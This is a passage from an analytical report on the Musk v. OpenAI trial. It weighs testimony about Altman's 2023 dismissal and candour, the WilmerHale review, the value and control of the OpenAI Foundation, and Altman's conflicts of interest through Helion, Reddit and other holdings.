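Altman said he was so upset that he almost did not return, but was "willing to run back into a burning building". Molo pointed out that Altman had set conditions, including the departure of the old board. WIRED describes texts from that weekend in which Altman, Nadella and Bret Taylor discussed directors who would suit all three. Taylor became chairman. Altman answered that he had needed these reassurances, and that the old board itself had appointed the new members and rehired him.

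The condition was understandable, as few chief executives would work for people who had just fired them without saying why. It also left most of the directors with complaints about his honesty without the power to pursue them. At about 2:30 that Monday morning, Altman texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". If he meant it, he was not simply holding out for control. In a 2024 podcast that Molo played to the jury, Altman said that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a failure of governance.

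### Does "misunderstanding" answer Murati?

The word fits some of the complaints reasonably well. A chief executive and his directors can disagree in good faith about which product launches the board needs to hear about, and Altman may not have realised how uninformed the directors felt.

Altman's general explanation fits Murati's specific accusation much less well. She was not a director, so his statement that he did not try to deceive the board does not cover her. She could have misunderstood him, or he could have misunderstood the lawyers, only if Kwon said something ambiguous or changed his advice between the two conversations. That is possible, and Murati herself described the difference between the two men's accounts as "misalignment". But Altman does not seem to have told the jury that this happened.

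Kwon, who still worked at OpenAI, could have supported a more specific reply from Altman, but the main news reports mention no testimony from Kwon. OpenAI may have chosen not to call him for tactical reasons, since its lawyers had limited time and the episode had nothing to do with Musk's donations. But anyone judging Altman's honesty has only Murati's sworn account and no detailed reply to it. Altman probably did tell her something untrue, though it is less certain that he knew it was untrue.

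The model went through the review anyway, so the statement didn't affect the launch. It still matters because a technology chief has to be able to trust what her boss tells her about safety checks, and Murati evidently felt she had to verify it.

### Why so many people wanted him back

The staff revolt is the strongest evidence of Altman's support inside OpenAI, but we can learn little from it about his candour. In their letter, the employees complained about the "process through which you terminated Sam Altman". They had not read Sutskever's memo, which he had shown to nobody else at OpenAI, except, he thought, Murati, before sending it. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had helped bring about the firing. Employees therefore signed the letter without knowing that Murati, whose name came first on it, had supplied much of the evidence against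 Altman.

They also had a lot of money at stake. Heath reports that Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella an estimate that buying out employees' shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Many employees presumably also liked working for Altman, and the board, which would not explain itself, gave them no reason to change their minds.

Murati could reasonably have thought both that Altman was a bad manager and that losing him so suddenly would be worse. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She also said that her problems with Altman continued after he returned: he was slow to decide, avoided controversial decisions and told people what they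 wanted to hear.

Toner was less forgiving. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told the staff what she had told the directors, some of them might have hesitated to sign. But although Murati had complained about Altman, the reports of her testimony do not show that she asked for his dismissal.

Sutskever did want Altman dismissed. He told the jury that the firing was a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Within days he regretted it and changed sides because, he said in his deposition, he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. OpenAI's collapse would also have cost him vested shares worth about $4 billion, as implied by Lightcap's two figures, though he testified that on the day after the firing he had not been concerned about losing his equity.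 Whether or not money influenced him, he changed sides because of what he thought would happen to the company, and he did not say that he had been wrong about Altman.

The other directors were willing to take more risk. Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her position was defensible, since as a director of a charity she had a duty to its mission and not to the company's survival, but it was also likely to alarm OpenAI's employees.

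OpenAI's lawyers used Toner's views and the merger talks to suggest that she favoured Anthropic. Sutskever remembered her as the most supportive of a merger, and she testified that it was "worth considering among our set of difficult options". But Sutskever said the proposal came after the firing, and he had heard only speculation about earlier contact. Her openness to a merger is therefore poor evidence of why she voted to remove Altman, though it may show what she was prepared to do once he had gone.

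Nadella criticized the board's competence, testifying that when he could get no details about the firing, he thought it was "sort of amateur city". Molo suggested that the phrase "not consistently candid" had already given him a definitive reason, but the phrase describes a fault without giving an example, and people at the time speculated about everything up to a crime. Nadella denied demanding that Altman be reinstated, though Microsoft did suggest 14 people for the new board, only one of whom, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Nadella wanted it stable, but he was in no position to say whether Altman had misled the directors.

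### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board promised an independent review when Altman returned. A committee that included Taylor and the economist Larry Summers hired WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. The judge kept the review out of the trial, but Zilis told jurors she was troubled that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

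According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in the board's relationship with Altman and a loss of trust. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Conduct that does not oblige a board to fire someone may still be a good enough reason to do it, so Good Morning America went too far in reporting this last finding to mean that the removal was not warranted. Taylor himself said the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

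The criticism of the board's process is convincing because two of the directors confirmed it. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner conceded that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files. It is hard to call that a "deliberative review process", as the board did in its announcement. The directors were afraid that Altman would stop them if he found out, and his return within days suggests they were right to worry about his influence. Giving him a hearing might have ended their attempt to remove him, but it might also have forced them to check the second-hand parts of Sutskever's memo.

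WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or statements to investors and customers. This fits Murati's testimony better than McCauley's, since three of the incidents McCauley listed involved safety reviews. Her testimony is still consistent with the finding if the directors cared less about the models' risks than about whether Altman had told the truth about the reviews.

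But the summary does not explain why the directors lost trust, as 9to5Mac (2024) pointed out at the time. "Breakdown of trust", the phrase Altman also used in court, could describe a board's reaction to a chief executive who lies to it or to an honest one who communicates badly.

The review's independence is also in question. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him for the board and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned their long acquaintance as a possible conflict. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

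OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's inquiry, and there may be no full report to publish. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* says that WilmerHale produced nothing in writing, and that six people close to the inquiry alleged it was designed to limit transparency. Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote the investigation, said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that some insiders felt things had been "deliberately not documented". These allegations come from unnamed people, but OpenAI could answer them by releasing whatever WilmerHale gave it.

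The lawyers' interview notes from early 2024 would be especially useful if the lawyers spoke to Kwon, D'Angelo and Lightcap, because the accounts of their conversations come from other people. The safety board's records should show whether it had approved the three GPT-4 enhancements by the time Altman said it had. Any messages between Altman and Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo would be even more useful, because they could show what Altman had heard from the company's lawyers before he spoke to Murati.

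## Does OpenAI's structure still serve the charity?

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023 because they ran a nonprofit that controlled the company. That structure has since changed, and at trial Altman defended the result mostly by pointing to the nonprofit's wealth. Musk's lawyers replied that the charity should be even richer and that it no longer controls much. These complaints need separate answers, because a charity can gain billions of dollars while losing control of the company that produced them.

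### The three structures

| | 2015 to 2019 | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A nonprofit alone | The nonprofit and a capped-profit subsidiary | The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC |
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit's board chooses its own members | The same board also controls the subsidiary | The Foundation's board chooses its own members and appoints all the company's directors |
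| Who owns it | Nobody | Investors and employees hold capped interests, and the nonprofit is entitled to the rest | At the start: the Foundation 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, employees and other investors 47 percent |
| Where profit goes | Back into the nonprofit's work | To investors up to the cap, then to the nonprofit | To all shareholders in proportion to their shares |

In 2019 OpenAI set a generous cap on its first investors' returns of 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion before the nonprofit got anything from that stake. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which its founders thought might happen if it built AGI. Daily Journal reports that the term sheet also urged investors to think of their money as if it were a donation.

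In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Critics petitioned the California attorney general to stop it, and in May 2025 the company dropped that part of the plan, which had drawn the most criticism, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. In a letter later that month, OpenAI (2025) still told the attorney general that many of the petition's legal arguments, some of which Musk was also making in court, "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

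The structure that OpenAI adopted that October gives the Foundation more power than its 26 percent stake alone would. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It does so through special voting rights. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) ties the Foundation's control to its Class N shares, and the Foundation keeps that control for as long as it holds them. New investors can therefore reduce the Foundation's share of the profits without reducing its power to choose directors.

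The Delaware Attorney General (2025), Kathy Jennings, also set conditions for not objecting. She wanted OpenAI's safety mission to come before the company's financial interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, and that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* lists further terms. The company's senior people must report to both attorneys general every quarter, and the Foundation must give them 21 days' notice of any restriction on its governance rights. Either attorney general can go to court over a dispute.

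### Altman's $200 billion

Altman told the jury that each investment and each change of structure had been the best way to fund the nonprofit. He said he did not believe anything else he could have done would have put "much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit". John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI as an expert on corporate governance, used the same figure, and so did Eddy in her closing argument.

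Whether it is right depends on the size of the Foundation's stake. OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its latest funding round. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $222 billion, and a 22.5 percent stake about $192 billion. The 26 percent figure dates from October 2025, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer one. But the Foundation's percentage must have fallen by May 2026, because the company had sold a lot of new shares since October.

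OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) valued the company at $730 billion before the new money came in, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that investors agreed to add $122 billion. The existing shareholders were left with 730/852 of the enlarged company, or about 86 percent. If the Foundation had 26 percent before the round, its stake fell to about 22.3 percent, worth $190 billion. This agrees with OpenAI's statement in February that the stake was worth "over $180 billion". Amazon promised $35 billion of the new money only on certain conditions, but the Foundation's stake is worth $190 billion with or without that money, because Amazon gets no shares for money it hasn't paid.

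So Altman's number was a little high for the shares alone. But the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which it valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, bringing the total to about $217 billion. WIRED reported that he put the nonprofit's stake at more than $200 billion, which is fair if the stake includes the warrant.

Coates told jurors that OpenAI "took $60 million" and "grew it into $200 billion", according to KTVU. He was surely right that growth of more than 3,000 times is very rare. But the comparison may leave out much of what the nonprofit contributed, such as its research and its name. Luciano-Adams reports that the nonprofit received its 26 percent stake in return for intellectual property.

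The charity began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion in shares and rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had exchanged its old rights over the company for stock, so whether the exchange made it richer depends on what those rights were worth.

### Could donors have paid for it?

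Molo suggested that OpenAI could have stayed a nonprofit and sought donations. He told Altman that Stanford had recently raised more than $3 billion in a year, and that other nonprofits raise billions too. Altman said he was not familiar with the Stanford figure but accepted the general point. Molo then suggested that the nonprofit would have "much, much, much more money" if it had sought donations. Altman disagreed, saying that the more the for-profit could raise, the more the nonprofit benefited.

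A charity raising $3 billion a year would need nearly 67 years to collect $200 billion. That comparison is slightly unfair to Molo, because OpenAI did not need $200 billion to do its research. Microsoft invested $13 billion in total, which a charity with Stanford's donors could raise in a little over four years.

But the nearly $50 million OpenAI raised in 2018 was only about a sixtieth of what Stanford raised in Molo's example. Altman testified that Musk had supplied only 28 percent of the nonprofit's funding between 2015 and 2020. Since Musk gave about $38 million, the total must have been roughly $136 million. Altman said he had given more than $20 million in cash himself.

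Molo's argument is stronger for the years after November 2022, when ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. A donor takes no share of the profits, so a dollar given is worth more to a charity than a dollar invested. News reports of the trial do not mention any attempt to raise billions in donations then. Such an attempt might well have failed, since few donors can give that much and OpenAI was already partly a business. On the evidence, Altman was right about 2018 and probably right about later years, though nobody seems to have tried to raise that much in donations.

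### The profit caps

In his closing argument, Molo said that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the mission when they removed the caps on investors' profits. He told jurors that the charity's funds were "not supposed to make employees and their for-profit partners Microsoft rich." Altman said the leadership removed the caps only after it changed its view of what OpenAI needed to stay competitive. This makes commercial sense, because an investor who can buy ordinary shares in a rival will pay less for shares with capped profits, or won't buy them at all.

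The cost to the charity is harder to see because it lies mostly in the future. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received little from a moderate success but most of the proceeds from a huge one. With ordinary shares, it gets roughly a fifth in either case. That is a good trade if OpenAI becomes a successful software company. It looks worse if OpenAI builds AGI and captures a large part of the world economy, the outcome the founders had in mind when they set up the charity.

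Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought the charity had been underpaid. He argued that a sale at fair market value would have left it with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so half would have been about $250 billion, nearly twice the $130 billion in stock that the charity received. If Mowshowitz was right, the directors could have bargained harder, and Altman was wrong to say that nothing else he could have done would have produced much more than $200 billion.

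How much harder is uncertain, because Microsoft and the other investors had their own rights and would have had to accept the terms. Jennings's office hired an investment bank, Moelis, to help it judge whether the deal treated the nonprofit fairly, and she did not object to the result. That is some evidence against Mowshowitz's estimate, although a regulator can accept a deal that isn't the best one available.

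The warrant partly replaces what the charity lost. If OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the higher the price, the more shares it gets. Ignoring the effect of new shares, OpenAI would have to be worth over $5 trillion in 2040. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not said how many shares the Foundation would get, so outsiders can't tell how much of the old arrangement the warrant restores.

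Molo also used the "bait and switch" texts of October 2022, in which Altman agreed that Microsoft's coming investment felt bad, to suggest that Altman knew he was doing something wrong. According to Daily Journal, that investment, made in 2023, removed the caps. OpenAI's own account suggests they were removed later, because it describes the move to ordinary stock for all holders as part of the October 2025 restructuring. Not for Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, also dates the previous structure from 2019 to 2025.

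If the caps did last until 2025, the texts cannot be an admission about removing them. They are still awkward for Altman, because he knew in 2022 that the charity's largest early donor felt cheated by OpenAI even with the caps in place, and he helped abolish them three years later. But Altman's offer of equity in the same exchange suggests he thought Musk was upset about missing out on the profits. If so, the two men were discussing who should benefit from the company rather than discussing the charity.

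### Why shares are not cash

The Foundation could not have spent the $200 billion Altman cited when he testified. OpenAI was private, so its shares had no public market. The $852 billion valuation came from investors buying about 14 percent of the company, and the Foundation would probably have had to accept a lower price to sell a larger block. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted in January 2026 that much of the Foundation's wealth existed only on paper.

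An initial public offering would make selling shares easier. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, a few weeks after the trial, but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

Altman gave the same reason when Molo asked why the nonprofit had gone so long without any full-time employees. He said its main funding was equity, which was not liquid, and that it had not had "the ability to make grants until very recently". This was not quite accurate, because the nonprofit reported about $2.6 million in grants under one programme in its tax return for 2023. The programme's work had included a study of basic income and partnerships with journalism organisations. Toberoff exaggerated when he told reporters that the nonprofit had been "an illusion" from 2018 to 2024 and had done nothing to further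 the mission.

Altman's answer also explains the lack of grants better than the lack of staff. The nonprofit was supposed to supervise one of the world's most important AI companies, and it could have hired a few people to do that without billions of dollars. Without staff, its directors had to rely on Altman and his executives for information, which could leave them badly informed. Toner, for example, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

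The Foundation has since become more active. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion and announced its first senior appointments, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba (Fortune, 2026). Altman told jurors about its plans for research on Alzheimer's disease and on AI resilience, which means protection against harm that AI might do. Its grants had been modest until then. Inside Philanthropy (2026) lists $40.5 million in December 2025 and $9.5 million in June 2026, both from a fund for community groups. 凤凰网 reported that by early December the Foundation had approved commitments worth $1 billion over eight months and had paid out hundreds of millions.

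A billion dollars is a lot for a new grantmaker, but it is only 0.6 percent of the $167 billion. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which here would be over $8 billion. The rule does not apply to OpenAI's charity because it still counts as a public charity despite its name, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. In October 2025 the Foundation's chairman announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, without a timetable (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

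The charity is much richer than it was in 2018, and probably richer than donations would have made it, but it may have sold its old rights for too little.

### Who would dismiss Altman?

Altman told the jury that at every step he had done his best "to maximize the value of the nonprofit". But the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and money helps with that only if the Foundation spends it well. A charity was also in charge partly so that it could overrule the company when profit and safety conflicted.

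Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the Foundation and the company, and that he sat on the board that chooses the chief executive. "Do you think you'd ever fire yourself?" he asked. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman resisted the question for a while before saying, "I have no present intent of doing so." Daily Journal gives his answer as "no current plans".

The question was a weak argument, because many chief executives sit on their own boards and nobody expects them to vote for their own dismissal. OpenAI says the Foundation's seven other directors are independent. Those seven could remove Altman without his vote.

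The more serious problem is that the two boards have almost the same members. Every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The Foundation's directors are therefore mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". That helps a company that has to make quick decisions, but supervisors usually need some independence from the people they supervise. The attorneys general evidently agreed, since they required a second director to leave the company's board by October 2026.

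Adam D'Angelo is the only one of the seven who was on the board that dismissed Altman. The others joined after Altman made his return conditional on a new board. This does not make them loyal to him, and some have distinguished careers that they would not want to damage. But they know that, except for D'Angelo, the directors who dismissed him lost their seats.

Altman himself called that episode a governance failure in the podcast clip that Molo played. He had been asked whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first, and he began by saying that no one person should have total control and that he wanted "a robust governance system".

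Little in the new structure would prevent a repeat of 2023. The old board had every legal power it needed to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal failed because employees with valuable shares threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Employees still own shares, which are now worth far more, and the company has many more investors who would be alarmed by a sudden dismissal. The 21 days' notice and the regular meetings with attorneys general protect the Foundation's formal rights. They might also give a future board someone to turn to, which the directors of 2023 did not have.

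### What the experts said about control

Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, testified for OpenAI that for-profit affiliates are "pretty much the norm" among large nonprofits. His examples included the food company Newman's Own, the chocolate maker Hershey and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. These examples show that a charity is allowed to control a business.

The comparison with other charity-controlled companies is less helpful on whether OpenAI's charity controls its business. Mozilla and Newman's Own belong entirely to their charities, so they have no outside investors expecting a return. Hershey is a closer match to OpenAI because it has public shareholders and a charitable trust that controls it through shares with extra votes. But releasing a new chocolate bar doesn't raise the same safety concerns as releasing an AI model, and Hershey's trustees do not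 have to decide when to forgo profits for public safety.

Kolter came closest to addressing that problem. He told the jury that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He is an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and probably knows more about the company's safety decisions than any other outside director. But he joined the board only in August 2024, so he could not speak about the incidents that troubled Murati and McCauley. He was also, in effect, assessing his own committee's work.

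Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen took the opposite view when the restructuring went through, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The board did dismiss Altman in 2023, so "ever" is too strong, but it took him back five days later, which supports Weissman's broader point. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of California nonprofits, asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

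CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes the nonprofit as only "nominally in control" and reports concerns that OpenAI might be misusing its charitable tax exemption. The coalition Not for Private Gain noted that the Foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but not the sole right to remove them. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, though the Foundation would choose the replacement. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the coalition's letters, welcomed the requirement that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security.

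In a brief that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed with Gonzalez Rogers in April 2025, twelve former employees argued that OpenAI's nonprofit would violate its own mission if it gave up control of the business. If they are right, $200 billion would not make up for losing that control. OpenAI was then planning to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan in May, so the formal structure now meets their main demand. One of the twelve also called Altman a person of low integrity and accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticising the company.

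The safety committee's power to halt a release is the best test of whether OpenAI's structure still serves the charity in substance. That power would apparently also bind Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate partner. Altman testified that if OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to commercialise some research, "Microsoft doesn't get that either".

Using that power would be expensive for the charity. If the committee stopped a major release and the company's value fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion on paper, more than 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Under the caps, it had no ordinary shares that could lose value. OpenAI presents the change as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth", and impact and growth probably go together most of the time. News reports of Kolter's testimony mention no release that his committee has stopped, though perhaps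 none has needed stopping.

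## Did Altman's private investments conflict with his role?

Altman holds no shares of his own in OpenAI, so he would lose very little directly if its value fell, while the Foundation would lose billions of dollars. His fortune is in other businesses, several of which have deals with OpenAI. At trial, Molo argued that Altman had used his position to make those stakes more valuable. The argument was relevant mainly to whether the judge should remove him, since the investments have little to do with what he promised Musk.

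### The companies in the exhibit

Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and the value of Altman's stake in each at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives values for the most important holdings, which total more than $2.5 billion. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that followed the testimony on the court's audio stream, adds details about Helion and Reddit.

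| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Deal with OpenAI | What the board knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion, fusion power | About $1.65 billion, roughly a third of the company | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 on future electricity | He had disclosed his stake, and he asked the board in late 2022 to explore a deal |
| Stripe, payments | $633 million | Terms not reported | Not reported |
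| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Partnership, terms not reported | Not reported |
| Cerebras, AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | Not reported |
| Reddit, online forums | None, but more than $600 million when it went public in 2024 | $200 million data deal in May 2024 | By his account, the board asked him to take part and kept final approval |

The other four were the HR software maker Lattice, the device maker Humane, the drug developer Formation Bio, and a company called Software Applications.

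The size of a deal is a poor measure of the conflict of interest. Cerebras got the largest contract in the table, but Altman's stake in it was less than a thousandth of his wealth, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. OpenAI's founders had considered merging with Cerebras in 2017, so OpenAI had its own reasons to be interested in the chips. Helion deserves most of the attention because it accounts for about two-thirds of the money.

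### Helion

Helion is trying to build the first fusion power plant. It has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity commercially. Altman first invested in 2015, became its chairman and put in another $375 million in 2021. He told jurors that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal.

Shivon Zilis, who was then on the board, did not like the idea. She testified that it "felt super out of left field" and that she wondered why OpenAI would "place a major bet on a speculative technology", according to a Business Insider report quoted by Slashdot. It also bothered her that Altman and Brockman were both investors, though she acknowledged that they had told the board. Her testimony therefore supports Altman on disclosure, but it suggests that disclosure did not reassure her.

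Zilis's doubts about the technology were reasonable, but Altman's proposal had some basis. OpenAI needs huge amounts of power, and Microsoft has separately agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first plant starting in 2028.

OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". By his own account, he stepped aside only after proposing and recommending the deal. He said OpenAI had never received power from Helion, and that he knew about the March 2026 agreement but not its details. He left Helion's board, also in March 2026.

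A larger proposal is harder to defend. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had asked OpenAI to invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. Altman's own stake would then have been worth over $10 billion on paper, so the deal could have made him about $9 billion richer.

OpenAI refused to invest in Helion. According to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of the Journal's article, it instead took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used that deal to attract other investors. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) reports that Thrive Capital, which also invests in OpenAI, put money into Helion in June at a $15.5 billion valuation, and estimates that Altman's stake was then worth at least $4.1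 billion. The article is openly hostile to Altman, so its figures need some caution. If they are right, his stake more than doubled in value within six months, although OpenAI had not bought any electricity.

The June price was also less than half of what Altman reportedly wanted OpenAI to pay. The episode is the best evidence that OpenAI needs its safeguards and that they can work, since the deal was proposed but OpenAI refused it.

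### Reddit

Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading OpenAI's negotiations with Reddit while he held a large stake in Reddit. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said that other people were in the room and that "we decided that the board would approve any final terms". He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

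Recusal usually means staying out of the negotiations as well as the final decision, but Altman took part in the negotiations and left only the decision to others. The arrangement may still have been sensible if he really knew the dispute best. But directors who see only the finished terms can't easily tell whether a negotiator without Reddit shares would have got better ones. There is no evidence in news reports of the trial that OpenAI overpaid.

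Myrow (2026), in *Sam Altman's testimony begins in Musk trial*, pointed out that circular deals, in which a company buys from its own investors, are common in Silicon Valley and that Musk makes them too. This is a fair point about Musk, but it is less relevant to Reddit, where the problem was that Altman had an interest on both sides.

### How much Altman disclosed

Altman told the jury that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reports. Bret Taylor supported him, testifying that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor joined the board only when Altman returned in November 2023, so he could vouch for Altman's conduct in the Reddit deal and both Helion agreements but not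 in anything earlier.

OpenAI's former directors had not known that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Rude Vulture, a celebrity news site and not an ideal source, quotes deposition testimony about how they found out. Entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked Adam D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest, D'Angelo asked his fellow directors, and "in the resulting back-and-forth, we learned that Sam was the owner". Owning a fund on paper does not prove that he profited from it, but directors should not have to learn about such ownership through questions at a gathering.

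The Journal also reported that some board members were unaware of, or uncomfortable with, Altman's proposals for Helion and for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office had invested. He had approached Stoke in the summer of 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. The summary does not distinguish the directors who were unaware from those who were uncomfortable, and only a director's being unaware would contradict his testimony. "Fully disclosed" seems accurate for his Helion stake but too strong for his interests as a whole.

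### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified about AI regulation to a Senate subcommittee. The official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no, he was "paid enough for health insurance", and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI", which he confirmed when Kennedy asked, "Really?" Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman answered, "I'm doing this because I love it."

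Three years later he confirmed to the jury that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he used to run. He had a stake in a Y Combinator fund that had invested in OpenAI. AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, describes how he and Molo argued over what it means to be a "passive owner of many venture funds" and whether Kennedy was a sophisticated investor. A sophisticated investor might have known to ask about indirect holdings.

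Altman's answer was true in the ordinary sense of "equity". He held no shares in OpenAI, and people whose pension fund owns some Apple stock don't usually say they have equity in Apple. But the answer was incomplete, because he would gain, at least slightly, if OpenAI did well, and he was offering his lack of equity as proof that he wasn't in it for the money. In an interview published in October 2026, he described the interest as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". Its value does not seem to be public.

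Altman also left out his investment in Helion, which was probably more important than the Y Combinator interest. He had put $375 million into the company in 2021 and had recommended it to OpenAI's board only about six months before the hearing. Kennedy seems to have been asking about Altman's pay, in a short and mostly joking exchange, and Altman had no obligation to list his investments. But anyone listening would have wrongly concluded that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's decisions.

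### His own gifts to OpenAI

Altman's donations are some evidence against the idea that he joined OpenAI to get rich. According to Bloomberg, he testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and later gave employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. OpenAI had no shares to give in its early days, so these were presumably interests in other companies. Elsewhere in his testimony, he said his gifts came to more than $20 million in cash.

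The figures do not necessarily conflict, since the $3.75 million was what he gave at the start and he may have given more cash later. Alternatively, the $20 million could be his total including the equity, which would make the equity worth about $16 million and "cash" a slip by Altman or by whoever wrote it down. The trial transcript or the nonprofit's donation records should show which is right. Either total is smaller than Musk's $38 million, though still a lot to give to a research lab that might have failed. The size of his donations has no bearing on how he handled Helion years later.

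### What disclosure and recusal can cure

Disclosure lets the other directors discount a recommendation from someone who stands to gain by it, but only if they know about all of his interests and have the time and independence to act on them. Toner's board was often badly informed, so it was poorly placed to judge complicated deals with its chief executive's companies.

Recusal keeps Altman from casting the deciding vote, but his employees still know what he owns. In its letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) quotes the Journal's report that some employees were "unnerved" by the Helion investment proposal and avoided a Slack channel about it because they worried that their comments might end up in court. These employees were among the people who should have been telling the board whether the investment was a good idea.

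OpenAI also could not solve the problem by handing such decisions to its president, Brockman, because he was an investor in Helion too. The committee's letter says that he also holds stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

Altman could still become much richer if OpenAI signed a deal with Helion, even if he left the room for every vote on it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, which ended his duty to look after its interests, but he kept his shares. To end the conflict altogether, he would have to sell them or give up any profit that came from OpenAI's business. He had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025, too late to remove the conflict over OpenAI's 2024 deal with Reddit.

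Altman's lack of OpenAI shares, which he has often presented as a sign of good faith, makes this conflict worse. If OpenAI overpays Helion by a dollar, Altman bears almost none of the loss, while his share of Helion's gain is about 30 cents. A chief executive with a large stake in OpenAI would bear at least some of the loss. Altman now regrets his choice, but for a different reason. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair that having no equity had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think that way about money.

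### The inquiries

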